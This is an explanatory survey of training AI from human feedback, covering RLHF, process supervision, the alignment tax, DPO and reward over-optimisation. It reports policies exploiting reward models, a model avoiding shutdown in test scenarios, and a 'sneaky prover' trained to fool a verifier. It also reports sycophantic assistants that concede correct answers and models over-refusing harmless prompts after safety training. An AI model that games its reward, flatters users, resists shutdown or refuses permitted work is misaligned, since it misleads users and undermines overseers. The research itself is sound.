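A person may recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one or write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested whether that recognition is enough to train an AI system, using an early version of what became RLHF. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from those choices while the policy was trained on the rewards it predicted, and people compared new clips as the behaviour changed.

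On simulated robot tasks, learning from about 700 human comparisons nearly matched learning from the programmed reward. The Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. People's comparisons covered less than 1% of the system's experience and took them between half an hour and five hours per experiment. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no programmed reward.

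In a few cases, human feedback worked better than the programmed reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this helped the robot learn to walk. In the driving game Enduro, a standard learning method rarely overtook another car by chance, so it got almost no reward to learn from. People gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. In both cases, people rewarded useful intermediate behavior that the programmed reward ignored or rewarded too weakly. A better programmed reward might have done the same.

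When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy could reach behaviour that the reward model had never learned to judge. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is much like the problem with copying an expert's laps, since the feedback no longer covered what the learner was doing. (Comparisons also depend on people judging correctly, which gets harder as the work becomes more difficult.)

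### Marking the steps or only the answer

A person can grade a solution to a mathematics problem by marking every line or by checking only the final answer. Checking only the answer takes less work, but it misses errors when a student makes two mistakes that cancel out and still gets the right number. Researchers call feedback on each step "process supervision" and feedback on the result "outcome supervision."

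In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school word problems. Both gave similar accuracy on final answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. But with feedback on the steps, or a reward model that approximated it, they reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Reward models trained only on final answers also learned to judge the steps fairly well, so some of the benefit was available without labelling each step.

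Process supervision also improved the answers on harder competition problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a reward model that picked the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison between them isn't entirely fair. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched solutions, but a large model supplied those labels instead of people.

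Software soon took over much of this work. Math-Shepherd, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. No one has to mark the steps by hand, but a wrong step can still score well if the model tends to correct itself later.

DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to mark steps reliably, and when a trained model did the marking, the policy could exploit its errors. They went back to checking final answers, and later used a model to grade proofs in DeepSeekMath V2. Human marking of every step was useful for a while, but it is no longer the usual way to train mathematical reasoning.

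### When self-play is not enough

In Go, human games gave a program a head start that it eventually didn't need, but StarCraft II was harder to learn without them. A player chooses among an enormous number of possible actions at each moment, and a plan may show results only after thousands of actions. A program that starts by acting at random is very unlikely to build a working economy, let alone discover a good strategy.

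*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that first learned from 971,000 recorded human games. During self-play, the training penalised it for moving too far from human behaviour and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening of a particular human game, which kept its strategies varied. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

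When the researchers removed these uses of human data in separate tests, performance fell, and the version that used no human data ended up far weaker. The tests had limited computing power, so they can't rule out that self-play would eventually reach the same level, but they do show that human games greatly reduced the exploration needed.

Self-play can also leave a program poorly prepared to work with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied a simplified version of the game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to fetch ingredients and serve soup without getting in each other's way. Programs trained by self-play scored very highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people. For example, two copies might settle on always walking clockwise around a narrow kitchen, and a person who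 walks the other way blocks them.

The researchers then trained a program with a partner that imitated recorded human players. It did better with real people than the self-play programs did, although it scored less than those programs scored with copies of themselves. For a system that has to work with people, human data can improve the result as well as speed up learning.

Programs can also learn to cooperate with people without recordings of human play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained a program with a varied group of self-play partners, including early versions that still played badly. People scored higher with this program than with one trained alongside an imitation of human players, and they preferred it. The original self-play programs seem to have needed a wider range of partners, and human data was one way to provide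 it. The researchers still needed people to play with the new program to find out whether it worked.

The case for staying close to human play is stronger in Diplomacy, where seven players move at the same time and their success depends on who supports whom. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program without human data on the version of the game that has no messages. The program was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game it developed conventions that didn't fit with those of programs trained on human games. A move that works very well among copies of the program may therefore be a serious mistake among players who don't expect it.

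The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues published *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their method starts with the probability $\tau(a)$ that a human would choose action $a$, then adjusts it according to the action's estimated value $Q(a)$:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The larger the number $\lambda$ is, the more closely the program follows human play instead of its own estimates of each move's value. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the program estimates the moves' values at 0.3 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it chooses B about 40% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it almost always chooses B.

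Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. Staying close to human play suited this game because the program had to predict and cooperate with people while looking for better moves.

### Hints for an office trainee

Language models can also benefit from human help after training, while they work. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, a simulated office in which a model attends meetings, checks records and finds information that its instructions leave out. On a subset of the hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.24 without help. Its score rose to 0.83 as people wrote it increasingly detailed hints about how to approach the tasks. Several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04.

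The difference is large, but some of it comes from the hints themselves. The tasks deliberately hide important clues, and a person who explains the overall plan removes much of what makes them hard. The difference is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned, though a fair one of how much a knowledgeable colleague can help. In a separate two-day experiment, GPT-4o's own notes from the first day even lowered its score on easy tasks from 0.61 to 0.50 on the second, apparently because it had few failures to learn from and the notes didn't fit the new ones.

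GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models need less help. Across all tasks, GPT-4o completed 13% without hints, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1, 35% for Gemini-3-Flash and 45% for GLM-5. Fu and colleagues didn't test the newer models with hints, so these results don't show how much of the 0.59 gain would remain.

### The price in human hours

A person who supervises HIL-SERL for two hours teaches one robot one skill, and the next task needs another session. The 800,000 step labels used in *Let's Verify Step by Step* would take about 2,200 hours at ten seconds each. But people can reuse a set of labels many times, whereas each live correction requires someone to be present.

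Software can also make some of the corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that decides when a robot needs help and which kind to give, then returns control to the policy. A person can still override it. People spend fewer hours on routine help as a result, but this doesn't settle how long they must watch when a single mistake would be serious.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block any action that would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. In games where the catastrophes were easy to recognise, the classifier prevented all of them without slowing the program's learning.

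The classifier was less reliable in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The program could gain from losing a life there, because it could then collect the level's easy points again. The classifier reduced these deaths but didn't eliminate them, and the program found situations where the classifier failed.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would need an impractical amount of human labour in harder environments. The amount depends heavily on how rare the catastrophes are. Suppose a classifier needs 1,000 examples of catastrophes and a person takes one second to check each action. The person must watch for about 28 hours if one action in 100 is catastrophic, but for more than three years without a break if the rate is one in 100,000.

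## Does training on human preferences make models less accurate?

Preference training can lower a model's scores on other tasks, sometimes by a lot, but some models lose nothing and a few improve. Researchers usually measure the loss as an alignment tax, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define as the score before training minus the score after it:

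$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's settings and $\Phi$ for its score on tests of general ability, such as mathematics or factual knowledge. If training lowers the score from 70% to 66%, the tax is 4 points. A negative tax means the training raised the score.

The result depends on which model the measurement starts from. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, so it leaves out anything the model lost while learning that. Other studies start from the base model. Many researchers also use "alignment tax" for losses from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and may not involve human comparisons. Those losses are only indirect evidence about the effect of training on human preferences.

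Averages can hide a loss too. In one experiment in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), preference training lowered a Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics from 37.1 to 32.5 and raised its score for following instructions from 33.6 to 41.1. Its average over eight tests still rose by 0.2 points.

### How strongly preferences change the answers

In RLHF, developers penalise a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that without this penalty the policy can degenerate into gibberish that happens to score well. With the penalty, training tries to maximise

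$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The reward for an answer $y$ is $r(y)$. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and it is zero if they haven't moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

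The symbol $\propto$ means that the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. If $\pi^*$ is the rescaled policy, the quantity that training maximises equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. KL is never negative, so this quantity is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, used a formula of the same form to stay close to human play.

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. If raters prefer one of the two answers by 1 point and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. Accuracy rises to about 95% if the raters prefer the right answer and falls to about 24% if they prefer the wrong one.

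Raising $\beta$ to 2 limits the damage, because the odds then change by a factor of only 1.65. Accuracy falls to about 59% when raters prefer the wrong answer, but rises to only 79% when they prefer the right one. A high $\beta$ therefore protects a model from bad judgments, but also makes it learn less from good ones. With $\beta$ at 0.5, raters would have to prefer the right answer about 65% of the time, over many questions like this one, to keep accuracy at 70%.

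Developers can also train on preferences without building a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$ plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for people's preferences gives a loss that training can reduce directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

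Here $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO with values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values generally made models follow the preferences more closely, and higher values preserved more of their general ability.

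### Why scores fall

The formula treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same settings for all of them. Training it to be polite can change settings it also needs for arithmetic, even if no rater preferred a wrong sum. Researchers call this forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues think it accounts for part of the alignment tax, but they also mention poor data, badly judged refusals and tests that react to small changes.

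A model may score lower after training without having lost the knowledge being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence from selected models that some kinds of later training change refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than underlying knowledge. A model trained this way might still be able to do a task but no longer do it when asked.

Preference training can also narrow a model's output without making any answer wrong. Suppose a model gives two correct explanations equally often, and raters score one of them half a point higher. The best policy gives that explanation 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. This is a loss for someone who wants a range of ideas, though not for someone who asks only once.

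The same process can make a model's confidence less accurate. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Suppose raters always score the model's most probable answer 1 point higher than the others because it is the most fluent. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model's confidence in that answer rises from 70% to 95%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

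Excessive refusal also lowers scores, because a model that declines a harmless question gets no credit for knowing the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on three sets of harmless prompts, including some that look dangerous. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused about 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. When the researchers added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded useful answers to them, refusals fell to 22%. The model's average safety score fell slightly, from 99.0 to 96.1.

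Finally, raters may reward the wrong answer, perhaps because it flatters them, and a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Better judgments are the natural remedy for this, but they wouldn't stop a model from forgetting. A developer can't tell which problem to fix from an accuracy score alone.

### What earlier language models lost

The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

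InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often.

But RLHF lowered the largest model's scores on several standard tests when the prompt contained no worked examples. The model lost 20.6 points on SQuAD, a reading test, and 14.5 on DROP, which often requires arithmetic with facts from a passage. It lost 3.8 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation.

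Ouyang and colleagues tried to reduce these losses by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text. The loss on SQuAD shrank to 4.5 points, and the loss on HellaSwag became a gain of 2.6 points. The loss on DROP barely shrank, to 12.3 points. The contractors liked the new model's answers as much as the earlier model's.

These tests also didn't represent what customers wanted. In a sample of their prompts, about 46% asked the model to write something and under 3% asked questions about a supplied text. A large drop in reading scores would have mattered to few customers, though it could have mattered a lot to those few.

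Larger models seemed to lose less ability from RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared models of many sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). After RLHF, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples, and about as well as before on tests with them. A larger network may be able to learn new behaviour with less disruption to its existing abilities, but size alone doesn't prevent losses, since they appeared in the InstructGPT model with 175 billion parameters.

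OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was about as accurate after RLHF as before, but its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, it averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. But on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

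*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with ordinary training on examples, using tasks such as summarising. Models trained with RLHF did better on inputs unlike those in training, but their answers to the same input were much less varied.

### Safety training and reasoning

More recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (March 2025) trained reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful questions. They used 1,000 examples and went through them five times. One set of examples had the same brief reasoning before every refusal, and another had long reasoning written for each question.

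The table below gives the main results for a model named s1.1-32B. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
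| Then trained on brief refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on brief refusals made the model very safe on this test but worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. This is probably because the training repeated the same short reasoning thousands of times, so the model learned to end its reasoning early. Training on reasoned refusals lowered reasoning scores by about 7 points on average, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

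The loss of accuracy also varied between models. After training on reasoned refusals, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 1 point on GPQA, the science test, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Their experiment is good evidence of what happens when a model trains only on refusals, but weaker evidence about a company's full training process, which can include reasoning training at the same time.

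In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek combined training on human preferences with extra reasoning practice, and the model's scores rose on all seven of the tests compared earlier. The reasoning practice may have hidden a loss of accuracy from the preference training, but users would still have ended up with a better model. Looking at the wider evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends that researchers measure safety and ability together, without assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

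### Remedies and their price

Training on less but better-chosen data can reduce the loss of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a full set of human comparisons about harmlessness, its average score on five general tests fell by 5.4 points. They then ranked the comparisons by how likely each was to do damage and trained a fresh copy on the safest 5%. That copy's average score fell by 0.9 points. It also matched people's rankings of new pairs of answers 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the copy trained on the full set.

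Kim and colleagues rank comparisons partly by how strongly the starting model already favours one of the answers. If it favours the answer people chose, it learns little from the comparison, and if it strongly favours the other, training has to change a lot to reverse that. They also avoid pairs of answers with very different lengths, because the model may learn about length instead of quality. Finally, they favour comparisons whose wording differs from that of general test material, mainly because models learned the preferences better from them.

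Training on a random 5% of the data reduced the loss in general ability almost as much, to 1.1 points, but the model matched people's choices only 52.3% of the time. Most of the reduction therefore came from using less data, while careful selection mainly helped the model learn what people wanted.

#### Removing the harmful part of an update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave the data alone and change the update itself. Each training step has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each setting would affect the model's errors. The researchers first compute gradients on small sets of ordinary examples, such as factual questions, to find directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that matter for general ability. They then remove those directions from the safety gradient $g$:

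$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

In a network with only two settings, the safety gradient might be $(3, 4)$ and the direction that matters for facts might be $(1, 0)$. The method removes the 3 and keeps $(0, 4)$. A very small step in this direction leaves performance on the chosen examples unchanged. Real steps are larger and the important directions shift, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

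They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with safety examples followed by DPO. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Safety, attempts to break its rules (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
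| Safety, requests from real chats (WildChat) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |

Projection recovered more than half of the lost ability to follow instructions, but it made the model somewhat less safe. The tradeoff was better on Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, whose instruction-following score almost returned to its starting level while its two safety scores barely changed overall. But its general knowledge score was lower with projection (70.6) than with ordinary safety training (72.1).

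Projection required moderately more computing. In a simpler test that used only safety examples, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. The older kind of remedy, mixing in 10,000 general examples, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use a gentler version that removes part of the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning. If $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient, they use

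$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

When the two gradients agree, the fraction is zero and nothing changes. The model also trains on reasoning problems throughout, and another AI model, GPT-4o, scores its responses for safety. People therefore make very few of the individual judgments.

The researchers applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 processors. The share of responses that passed a safety test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share whose reasoning also handled the risk properly rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, a small loss that still doesn't fit the claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax. The mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step, and small errors can add up over 500 steps.

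#### Starting before preference training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a base model's behavior before preference training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added machine-written documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the total text.

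The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. On scenarios that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, which suggests that adding examples of good behaviour was more effective than removing examples of bad behaviour.

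The difference lasted through later training on examples and preferences. When both models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary one chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other chose it 9% of the time.

Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues describe this as minimal, but some scores fell further. Adding the documents throughout training lowered a score for simple science questions from 85% to 74%. Adding them only near the end avoided most of that drop but lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

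There seems to be no public comparison from 2026 of a leading company's production model before and after preference or safety training. The R1 experiment comes closest in size, but outside researchers ran it on a model that DeepSeek had already finished. Most of the other results come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These results show that the loss of accuracy can be large and that developers can often reduce it, but they don't show how much today's largest commercial models have lost.

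### The cost of readable reasoning

People may also want a model to explain itself in a way they can follow, and training for this can make the model less accurate even when people always prefer the right answer. A simple example is DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, which equals the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. If the question is in English and 90 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.9.

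Guo and colleagues tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training when the reward was absent. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people found the result easier to read.

An argument written in one language can still be hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this harder problem in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics. They first trained a strong model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but people with little time to check its solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

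The researchers then set up a game with three roles. A small "verifier" model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful prover" earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky prover" earns rewards for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. After each round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover has to keep writing solutions that a much weaker model can follow.

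People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although only the small model had judged them during training. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax". Software can check answers in school mathematics, so a user there could reasonably choose the more accurate model and ignore its explanations. When an answer can't be checked this way, a person may have only the explanation to judge it by.

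The problem has persisted as models have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

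## What if the people judging a system know less than it does?

When people pick the wrong answer, the reward model learns to predict that choice, and training moves the system towards the mistake. The risk grows as the system improves, because its errors get harder to spot and its best answers may look odd to people who couldn't have found them. Yang, Xerri and colleagues add that once a model is about as good as its raters, it may no longer learn much from their feedback.

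Rating errors do less harm when they are independent. Suppose 11 people compare the same two answers, and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. The majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if all 11 share a misconception, the majority will be wrong whenever that misconception matters. They will also agree with each other, so a company that looks for disagreement among its raters won't notice the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work under the same conditions, which can also produce shared errors.

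### Chasing an imperfect score

When developers train a policy hard against a reward model, the quality of its answers usually rises at first, then levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people for an enormous number of judgments, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and used the large model to check whether the answers had improved.

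One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. True quality, measured from the starting model's average, followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}$$

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. If every answer it now gives is about 20 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 3. The number $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the small model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues fitted this $\beta$ to their results. It is different from the $\beta$ in the preference-training formula, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

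With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, quality reaches 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It falls back to zero, the starting model's level, at $d = 10$ and goes below that at larger $d$. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question, whereas the largest experiment used 60,000, or a $d$ of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000, which is much better evidence than fitting a curve afterwards. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

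Part of the explanation is that the answer with the highest score is often one the reward model happens to overrate. If these errors are independent of quality, and both follow bell curves of the same width, only half of the apparent improvement is real. But errors like these can only slow progress, and the measured quality fell. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

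Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Training on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

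More comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable improvement from $M$ comparisons when the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\text{improvement} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If data is the limit, doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies letting the policy move only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and moving further risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. It fitted well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. This is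 reassuring about careless raters, but the test did not cover raters who share a mistake.

Both groups defined the large model's scores as the truth. With human raters, there is also a gap between what they choose and what they would want if they fully understood the answer. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' choices would have repeated their mistake.

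### Going back to the raters

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as in the early experiments with backflips and Atari games. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than training on only the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample.

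A less hopeful result comes from *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), which argues that repeated training can reinforce errors because the reward model is retrained on the policy's own answers. Once the policy has found a blind spot in the reward model, it fills the new data with answers from that blind spot. Fresh ratings may often correct this. In the paper's small simulations, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the raters wanted, and enlarging it could help considerably.

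Their remedy makes the policy account for how the reward model will change. If an answer's score falls from 8 to 6 once the reward model has trained on new comparisons, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the method lowers the answer's reward in proportion. Gauthier and colleagues tried this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, with another small model supplying the preferences. An AI judge preferred the method's answers in 242 cases and those of ordinary repeated RLHF in 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the true preferences while choosing answers did better, winning 440 to 256, but developers normally lack that access, which is why they need a reward model.

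### Flattery

Favoring flattery is one error that many raters share. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief or gives up a correct answer because the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied that its answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?"

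They then analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of answers, of the kind companies use for training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. People still preferred the truthful answer most of the time, but they chose a convincing, flattering one over it often enough to matter.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in raters can grow. Suppose a user states something false, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, for agreeing. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, preference training with a KL penalty weight of 0.5 raises this to 36%. A weight of 0.1 raises it to about 94%,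 although the raters' bias hasn't changed. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time is safer under light training, since a weight of 0.5 raises its rate to only about 2%.

The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as how often they favour agreement, because a few firm rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but reject it 99% of the time in a tenth kind, where the falsehood is dangerous. If all ten kinds are weighted equally, the average reward favours correction.

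Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the answers endorsing the error scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. But because the model was instructed to endorse or correct the error, its answers may differ from those it would give without such instructions.

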